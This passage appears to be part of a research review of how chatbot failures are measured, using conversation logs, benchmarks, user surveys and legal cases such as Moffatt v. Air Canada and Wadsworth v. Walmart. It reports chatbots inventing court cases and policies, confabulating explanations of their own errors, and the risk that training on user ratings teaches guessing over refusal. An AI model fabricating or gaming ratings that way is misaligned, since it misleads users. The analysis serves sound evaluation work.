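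They also found that users' messages about failures tend to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a failure was 12% at the start and 30% right after another such message. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. A hard request or a user who objects readily would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the first failure caused the second. Later messages that didn't follow a failure would be a better baseline than messages at the start.

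Some failures span separate conversations in a log. In WildChat, users began 10.7% of sessions by repairing or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. The user in Erdal's collection who received a wrong account of the Nancy B. case did the same. A researcher who codes each conversation separately would see two requests and no repair.

### The Rifts benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, Rifts, of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. To choose them, they trained a small model to predict what a user would do next from the user's message alone, without the chatbot's reply. This is difficult, and the model scored only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. They kept messages for which its prediction was correct and especially confident.

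A chatbot passes a task if it asks a clarifying question where the user went on to address a failure or clear up an uncertainty, a follow-up question where the user went on to build on the reply, and neither in the remaining cases. The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 23% of the tasks on average. They passed 96% of the tasks that needed no question but only 2% of the others.

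Telling Llama 3.1 8B when to ask, based on the prediction model, raised its score to 54%. Part of that gain comes from how the test was made, because a similar prediction model had selected the test messages. Some of the required responses are also debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" is supposed to need clarification, but a short list of common causes would be a good first reply.

### Failures that users don't mention

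In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures whether or not the user reacted to them. They used 100,000 English WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, leaving out immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the final labels.

| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
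| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible: the user gave no sign | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: both kinds | 5,557 | 9% |

About 63% of the conversations contained a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of it. A company that relied on complaints and corrections to find failures would miss most of them.

However, users sent only one message in 63% of all conversations, a figure that matches the failure rate by coincidence. They had no later turn in which to object, so almost any failure in these conversations counts as invisible. Among failed conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%, which is a better estimate of how often people who kept talking let a failure pass.

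### Eight types of invisible failure

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible and mixed failures into eight "archetypes", and a conversation can fit more than one archetype. The museum examples here are invented.

| Archetype | What happens | Museum example | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence trap | The chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it | "At nine", when the museum opens at ten | False memory, outdated page or slip of reasoning |
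| Silent mismatch | A plausible reply answers a different question, and nobody remarks on it | The daily hours, when the user wanted the opening date | Misread intent or a missing detail |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal | A question about hours leads to a history of the building | Misread intent or neglect of earlier turns |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the reply hardly changes | "At nine" again after three corrections | Failure to use the correction; the first error could have any cause |
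| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses itself without acknowledging it | "At nine", then "At ten" | Unstable recall, faulty reasoning or giving in to the user |
| Walkaway | The conversation stops with the goal apparently unmet | The user leaves after "At nine" | Can't tell |
| Partial recovery | Someone notices the problem, but the fix is incomplete | The right museum, but still the wrong hours | Can't tell |
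| Mystery failure | The goal is unmet and no other type fits | None | Can't tell |

The first two types come closest to separating causes, because the confidence trap is a problem with the information and the silent mismatch is a problem with the request. But the confidence trap covers three of the five causes behind "At nine". An error that arises because the user didn't name the museum could also be coded as either type. If the user meant the maritime museum and got the art museum's hours, a coder who noticed the switch would choose silent mismatch, while one who didn't would see only a false opening time and choose confidence trap.

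Most of the other types describe how the conversation went, not why it went that way. The death spiral is also an odd kind of invisible failure because its definition includes repeated corrections and growing frustration.

The walkaway was the most common type, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. The annotator labelled only ten conversations as mystery failures, from which Potts and Sudhof conclude that their scheme has few blind spots. But they had told the annotator to use this label sparingly and to prefer another type "if one fits even partially", so the count was likely to be low.

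The types of failure also varied by subject. Silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, and confidence traps with factual questions. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see that it doesn't work.

### How the two-stage coding raised agreement

Potts and Sudhof first had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label conversations directly, but the two models didn't agree well enough. They then split the task into two stages.

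1. Three models (the first two and Claude Sonnet 4.6) separately tag each conversation with 63 possible signals, such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI".
2. The annotator reads only a short report of these tags, which shows where the three models agreed, and chooses the final labels.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for Opus and GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations.

| Label | Annotators read the report | Annotators read the conversation |
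| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible, invisible, mixed or no failure | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| All archetypes together | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Confidence trap | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Walkaway | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Death spiral | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Silent mismatch | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Contradiction unravel | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Partial recovery | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Drift | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The higher figures are much weaker evidence of accurate coding than they appear, because both annotators read the same report. If the report listed "factual error" for a correct reply, both would probably choose the confidence trap, and their shared mistake would count as agreement. Kappa for the type of failure fell from 0.84 to 0.77 when the annotators could also read the conversation, so part of the agreement came from withholding it.

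Agreement on the signals themselves is more informative, because the models tagged them separately. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed fairly well on what participants had written, with a kappa of 0.70 for a user correcting the chatbot and 0.81 for positive feedback. They agreed less on whether the chatbot had made a factual error (0.49) or missed the user's intent (0.55), and very little on whether it had silently assumed something (0.20), although these judgements matter most for finding causes.

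Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the labels were correct, because raters can make the same mistake, as Sadi and colleagues' raters did. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations while developing the archetypes, but they don't report how often the final labels matched human ones. They point out that checking a single conversation can take extensive research, which justifies checking only a small sample but not skipping the comparison.

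Both of them work at Bigspin AI and recommend the archetypes for monitoring AI products, so they may have an interest in finding that failures are common and hard to notice. They have published their data and code, which lets other researchers check the labels.

### When a user simply leaves

Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the walkaway, the most common archetype, is also the hardest to identify. A user who reads "At nine" and leaves may be satisfied, misled or fed up, and the log looks the same in each case. Even reading the conversations directly, their two annotators agreed on this label only 49% of the time.

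The annotator can try to judge whether the last reply met the user's need, but it has to infer that need from the user's messages. A message such as "When does the museum open?" may not contain enough information to identify the museum. If the annotator and the chatbot assume the same museum, the annotator will record a success even if the user meant a different one.

### The same questions put to newer models

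Potts and Sudhof used GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to generate new replies to 2,000 single-message conversations, to see whether newer models still fail in these ways. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models.

This is strong evidence of improvement, but the size of the drop is less certain. Opus 4.6 was both the annotator and one of the models tested, and it may miss errors that it would make itself. Potts and Sudhof note that an annotator detects failures more reliably when it is much more capable than the model it is judging. Opus 4.6 had that advantage when judging the original replies, but not when judging some of the new ones.

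They also report that most of the remaining failures were invisible. That was almost bound to happen, because the users who sent the questions never saw the new replies and so couldn't react to them.

Unlike some of the original replies, Sonnet's never went off topic. The share that went ahead where a clarifying question might have helped fell from 39.5% in the original replies to 21.7% in Sonnet's, and the share that silently assumed something fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. The share that gave more than the user needed rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. These shares are rough because the annotators agreed poorly on the last three signals, but they suggest that guessing at missing information declined more slowly than other problems.

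The 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main study's 63%. If 41.7% of single-message conversations failed, about 98% of the longer ones must have failed. Sampling error could explain only a small part of this, so either the coding treats nearly every longer exchange as a failure or the two rates aren't comparable.

### Fluent users and noticed failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used the same coding to ask whether skilled users get better results. They sampled 1,000 conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the user's fluency in each. Refining a reply over several turns counted toward fluency, and passively accepting it counted against.

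Failures occurred in 64% of conversations with the most fluent users and 24% of those with the least fluent. The most fluent users also brought harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. The published shares imply roughly these numbers for every 100 conversations.

| Outcome | Most fluent | Least fluent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible failures only | 38 | 3 |
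| Invisible failures only | 14 | 21 |
| Both kinds | 12 | Under 1 |
| No failure | 36 | 76 |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that novices experience invisible failures more often. This is true if we exclude mixed conversations, which contain both visible and invisible failures. If we include them, about 26% of conversations with fluent users contained at least one failure that the user didn't mention, compared with about 21% for the least fluent users. Fluent users also noticed many more problems.

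Fluency and visible failure are linked partly by definition, because pushing back makes a user look more fluent and also makes a failure visible. Visible failures could also make users look more fluent, since an obviously wrong answer gives any user a reason to object and refine the request. The fluency ratings apply to conversations rather than people, so an expert who asks one quick question may count as a novice.

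Potts and Sudhof found that fluency predicted success even after they accounted for conversation length, task complexity and subject. They advise developers to encourage users to engage more actively. The advice is sensible, but testing it would require an experiment that encouraged only some users to question the replies.

In 2023, a template for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney went viral, and WildChat contains many conversations that use it. They make up 4,335 of the study's 27,000 conversations. Nearly all are from before October 2024, and they account for about a quarter of the sample for those months. The replies often didn't match what the user had specified. Potts and Sudhof removed these conversations from the main fluency analysis, but their earlier paper covers much of the same period and doesn't mention them. The template may therefore account for a noticeable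 part of the 63%.

### Studies with data from AI companies

WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations, so they may not be typical of chatbot users. AI companies have far more representative logs but rarely let outsiders read them.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 249,834 conversations from the Claude website in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with its tool Clio, which uses models to label and group conversations so that nobody outside the company sees an individual one. The Stanford researchers designed the labels and received the totals.

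Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations, and users tried to recover from it in 78.7% of those. This and the finding that users ignore 79% of failures can both be true, because friction and failure are different. Friction includes useful exchanges that lead to a clearer request, and it is easiest to detect when the user does something about it. A false answer that the user believes may cause no friction.

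The labels need more testing. For each kind of label, Shao and colleagues compared a model's choices with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until it got all ten right. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because they used the same ten conversations for revising and testing. Even on ten new conversations, a labeller that is right only 74% of the time would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

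Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), searched about 1.5 million Claude interactions for signs of users losing control over their own judgements and decisions. To protect privacy, automated classifiers processed the conversations and no person read the originals. This allows a company to study conversations it couldn't publish, but outsiders can't check whether a particular label was right.

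### Checking a model's labels against people

Other log studies show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of the researchers labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels agreed well on whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use, with a kappa of 0.82. But when the model labelled a conversation as mainly expressing something, rather than asking or doing, it was right only 35% of the time. The study therefore treats its count for that category as an upper bound.

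People disagree about such labels too. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of nearly 135,000 conversations, two human annotators agreed 83.8% of the time on average, while the model matched the final human label 76.8% of the time. So part of the model's apparent error may come from categories that people also find hard to apply.

By this standard, Shaikh and colleagues have better evidence for their labels than Potts and Sudhof do. They compared GPT-4o-mini with three human annotators on ten dialogues from each collection, and its F1 score averaged 0.75 out of 1. But an error rate that is acceptable for common acts can badly distort the count of a rare one. Suppose 2% of 1,000 turns are clarifications, and the model finds all 20 but also mislabels 2% of the other turns as clarifications. The count will be about 40, and about half of those will be wrong.

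### How much the definition matters

The share of conversations found to contain a failure depends heavily on who or what codes them and what counts as a failure. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to search 507,729 English WildChat conversations from 2025 for chatbot errors. The model flagged 2.9% of the conversations, whereas Potts and Sudhof found failures in 63% of those in the earlier logs.

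Newer chatbots explain some of this gap. Potts and Sudhof estimate that the later logs also include over 200,000 conversations from a chatbot that someone connected to the game Blockman Go, mostly with very simple requests. If all 200,000 were in the 2025 set and none had an error, removing them would raise the rate only to about 4.8%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the annotator and the definition. Tchuindjo and colleagues wanted clear examples for a search benchmark, so they had less reason to find every failure.

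### Asking users what they wanted

A more direct check is to ask the users. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) compared people's reports of dissatisfaction with the next message they sent to ChatGPT. The message revealed dissatisfaction "to some extent", and a change in how the user wrote was a useful clue. But inferring dissatisfaction from the next message misses dissatisfied users who leave without sending one.

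Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from students for *MonitrLLM*, along with each student's purpose and opinion of the result. They counted a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated one. In one conversation, a student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the exchange 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript suggested a problem, but the student wrote that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time and that some citations were inaccurate too.

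## User reports and documented incidents

Users can describe problems that never appear in a chat log, such as an answer they later found to be wrong. But they can report only the errors they notice, so their reports leave out most of the failures that Potts and Sudhof call invisible. Users also tend to describe a reply without the rest of the conversation, which makes the cause of the error hard to work out.

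### What app reviewers complain about

In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) looked for reports of hallucination in reviews of 90 AI apps, including chatbots and image generators. The reviews were posted on the Google and Apple app stores from 2022 to 2024.

| Step | Reviews left |
| --- | --- |
| Collect the reviews | About 3 million |
| Keep those with words about AI features, such as "chatbot" | About 350,000 |
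| Keep those with words that suggest a hallucination, such as "made up" or "gibberish" | About 20,000 |
| Choose candidates to read | 1,000 |
| Keep those that two researchers judged to be clear reports of hallucination | 350 |

The researchers sorted the 350 reports into seven types, with a kappa of 0.78.

| Type | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual incorrectness | A travel guide called Paris the capital of England | 38% |
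| Nonsensical or irrelevant output | A story generator answered a request for a science fiction plot with a list of farm animals | 25% |
| Fabricated information | A recipe app invented a spice called "solar-salt" | 15% |
| Self-contradiction, change of persona, impossible images, or endless repetition | An assistant gave Saturday as the date of an event, then insisted on Tuesday | 22% in total |

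These types describe what the reviewer saw, and most of them could have several causes. The model may have listed farm animals because it misread the request, or because the app failed to pass the request to it. Some types also overlap. In the paper's sample annotations, a picture of a dog with five legs counts as fabricated information, although impossible images have their own type.

The shares also depend on the search words, which covered false, nonsensical, invented and contradictory output but not an assistant that misunderstood the user. The sample would probably have missed a review that said "it never does what I ask", so the study can't show how common intent mismatches are.

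The paper's headline figure is that about 1.75% of the 20,000 reviews reported hallucinations. The researchers read only 1,000 of those reviews and found 350 reports, so dividing by 20,000 treats the other 19,000 as if none reported a hallucination. The true share could be much higher. The paper describes the 1,000 both as a random sample from each app category and as the reviews that an algorithm ranked highest. If they were random, the best estimate would be 35%, or about 7,000 reviews. If they were the highest-ranked, the share among the rest is probably lower than 35%, by an unknown amount. Neither percentage measures how often the apps hallucinate, because most users never write a review and one review may cover months of use.

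Reviews that reported hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. Hallucinations surely annoy people, but part of this gap may come from how the reviews were selected, because the ranking algorithm gave extra points for low ratings and negative language.

### What users call hallucination

Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 Claude users, and 27% named hallucinations as a worry, according to ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*. That percentage doesn't measure how often errors occur, and people use "hallucination" to mean very different things.

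Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students for examples of hallucination. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems concerned wrong or nonexistent sources, and invented information was the next most common problem. The students also included incomplete or overly general answers, ignored attachments, repeated mistakes and excessive agreement. One complained, "I ask something and it gives another thing", which describes an intent mismatch. Another objected to the model "filling in assumptions that you as the prompter have not included".

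Shoufan and Esmaeil think that invented sources came up so often partly because they are easy to check. A student can search for a paper's title in seconds, but needs to know the subject to find a flaw in an argument. The students' own methods support this explanation, since more than half of their comments about detecting hallucinations described relying on impressions, such as whether the answer seemed illogical or too long. Some students asked the same question again and distrusted an answer that changed, but this method misses errors that persist across answers.

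In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One unsure participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Many of the 18% could reasonably have given the same answer.

Users' explanations of errors are even less reliable than their reports of them. Several of the engineering students thought that a chatbot looks up answers in a database and invents one when the search fails. In about 12% of the reactions to factual errors in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), users blamed human error, such as unclear input, but the reply alone isn't enough to confirm that.

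### Misread requests and false answers

In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked users about misunderstandings and inaccuracies separately. Participants went through their own ChatGPT conversations from the previous 30 days and marked replies that had disappointed them. For each reply, they chose one or more of seven reasons and rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10. After removing unsuitable entries, the researchers had 377 GPT-3.5 replies from 94 people.

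| Reason | Times chosen | Share of all choices | Average dissatisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread intent, instruction or context | 168 | 32% | 5.56 |
| Too general or unoriginal | 107 | 20% | 5.09 |
| Format, length or tone | 106 | 20% | 6.14 |
| Inaccurate or inconsistent | 83 | 16% | 6.52 |
| Unclear reasoning | 27 | 5% | 4.81 |
| Refusal | 27 | 5% | 6.37 |
| Unethical or biased | 4 | 1% | 6.25 |

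People could choose several reasons, so the shares are percentages of choices rather than replies. About 45% of the replies included a complaint about intent, and 22% included one about accuracy. Inaccuracy had the highest dissatisfaction score, but the researchers report a significant difference only between inaccuracy and answers that were too general.

Users notice misreadings much more easily than false statements, and the "intent" category is broad. It covers cases where the assistant misinterprets a question, understands an instruction but fails to follow it, or ignores an earlier turn. The user reports therefore don't establish that GPT-3.5 misread requests twice as often as it said something false.

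*UXBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark of user experience, has a similar mix of problems. Excessive length, intent mismatch and incomplete tasks account for 63.8% of its examples, and factual errors for 6.8%. Users complained explicitly in only 11.5% of the examples, but tried to recover from the problem in 39.7%.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* tested how well a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction, using the English conversations that Kim, Lee and colleagues had collected. In these conversations, 17.8% of user messages followed a disappointing reply. The best detectors scored about 33% on a measure where guessing would score 17.8%. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, replied "SHORTER", a clear complaint about length rather than truth.

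Interviews give more detail about what the assistant had been told. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports interviews with disabled people who use AI assistants. Five of them described an assistant ignoring a physical constraint they had stated, usually by assuming a non-disabled body. One of the five had described a wheelchair and an eye tracker in the assistant's standing instructions but still got unworkable suggestions. Another participant received a false claim about accessibility. A better source might have prevented the false claim, but it wouldn't have helped the wheelchair user, who had already supplied the relevant information.

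In *Feedback by Design* (2026), 10 of 16 interviewees named loss of context as a major failure, in which the assistant gradually drifted from the original goal. They described unreliable content as a separate problem. When a conversation went wrong, a common first response was to repeat or rephrase the request, which can help if the model misinterpreted it but gives the model no new facts.

User satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, but they preferred hallucinated answers to refusals. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings might therefore train it to guess rather than refuse.

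### One user's list of 22 patterns

*A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) lists 22 ways an AI system can fail during long collaborations. The list comes from one person's legal project, which involved more than 660 hours of work with Claude. Beyer also wrote the paper with Claude.

Beyer argues that "hallucination" is too vague to help users and splits it into six patterns. For example, "interpolation error" means filling a gap with something plausible, while "verification-induced fabrication" means confirming an answer without rechecking it when the user asks for a check. Users can watch for the second pattern, but others are defined by causes inside the model that users can't observe. An interpolation error and "retrieval contamination", where the model draws on the wrong associations from training, could produce the same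 false sentence, yet Beyer recommends supplying more source material for the first and warns that this could make the second worse.

Beyer's way of building the list adds to this problem, because when Claude made a mistake, Beyer often asked it what type of mistake it was. Yet one of the 22 patterns is that an AI system explains its errors with a coherent story made up afterwards, which Beyer describes as "almost always wrong". The list is best read as an experienced user's suggestions about what to look out for.

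### The Air Canada refund

Incidents that reach a court or tribunal are better documented than most complaints, although the records still have gaps. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as an example of harm from AI hallucinations. The decision, by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, doesn't establish that a language model was involved.

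On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to a screenshot of part of the reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page about bereavement travel, which said customers could not apply after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

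The decision doesn't include the wording of Moffatt's question or the whole conversation, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. ChatGPT came out almost three weeks after the exchange, and many customer-service chatbots at the time sent prepared replies.

| Possible cause | Evidence in the decision | What could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread intent | The reply is about the right subject, and it contradicts the airline's policy whatever Moffatt asked | Moffatt's exact words |
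| Missing detail | The reply explicitly covers people who have already travelled, so it doesn't seem to depend on a guess about that | The full conversation |
| Wrong or outdated source | The linked page had the right policy, but it isn't clear that the chatbot used that page | The chatbot's prepared replies or documents, with their dates |
| False memory | This is possible only if a language model wrote the reply | The system's design and logs |
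| Slip of reasoning | The system may have had the right page and misread it | The text it was working from |

A misread question or a missing detail can't easily explain a reply that was false for every customer. The other three causes remain possible. If an employee had written the wrong policy into a prepared reply, the chatbot would have worked as designed, and fixing the error would not have required a better language model. The correct page doesn't help to decide between these three causes, because researchers who sort errors by whether the context was sufficient need to know what the system received.

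### Eight invented court cases

In January 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawsuit about a fire, filed motions to exclude certain evidence from the trial. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist (United States District Court for the District of Wyoming, *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action*, 2025).

The lawyer who drafted the motions in limine had uploaded them to his firm's own AI platform and asked it to add federal case law from Wyoming. He then asked it to "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He also asked for a paragraph, supported by Wyoming federal cases, arguing that there was no evidence that a discarded cigarette had started the fire. He put the results into the filing without checking them.

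The platform failed by producing cases that weren't real. It is unlikely to have misinterpreted his requests, since they specified the type of source, the court and the argument, and the output had roughly the right form.

The order doesn't show where the invented cases came from. It doesn't identify the model, reproduce its replies, or establish whether the platform searched a legal database. If there was no search, the model probably wrote the citations from stored knowledge. If a search found nothing suitable, the model should have said so. If a search found real cases and the model replaced them with invented ones, the failure was in writing the answer. The court attributes hallucinations in general to flawed training data, but it took this explanation from a Google Cloud web page, not from an examination of the platform.

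The repeated requests may also have contributed. "Add more case law" implies that there is more to add, and models invented papers when Niimi asked them for ten journal articles. Any invented cases in the first reply could also have caused errors in later ones. Someone with access to the platform could test which conditions produce invented cases by running the same requests with and without a legal search, and with permission to report finding nothing, though the platform may have changed since January 2025.

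A footnote in the order shows why the full conversation matters. Walmart's side had filed a picture of ChatGPT identifying one of the nonexistent cases, which suggested that the plaintiffs' lawyers might have used ChatGPT. The court pointed out that ChatGPT's replies depend on earlier messages and that the picture might not show the whole conversation. ChatGPT might have been repeating a case name that someone had typed earlier.

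### Cause and responsibility

The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer, and the Wyoming court held the lawyers responsible for relying on their chatbot's answer. Neither body had to determine what had gone wrong in the software.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

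Under the federal rule that the Wyoming court applied, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and they can't delegate that duty. The court fined the lawyer who drafted the motions $3,000 and removed him from the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each. They had no part in generating the citations, but they had signed the motions without reading them.

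A model could invent a refund policy and a court case in the same way, yet the company might be liable for the policy and the user for the case. Different causes can also lead to the same liability. Air Canada would probably have been just as liable if an employee had typed the wrong policy by hand. Anyone who collects such incidents to study hallucination should therefore record the legal outcome separately from the cause, because a fine for a careless lawyer or a judgment against an airline doesn't show whether the prompt or the model caused the error.

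The cause of an error can still affect a legal case. Evidence that Air Canada had tested its chatbot and had no reason to expect the mistake might have helped the airline argue that it had taken reasonable care. Air Canada supplied no such evidence, so neither the tribunal nor later researchers had an explanation of the error.
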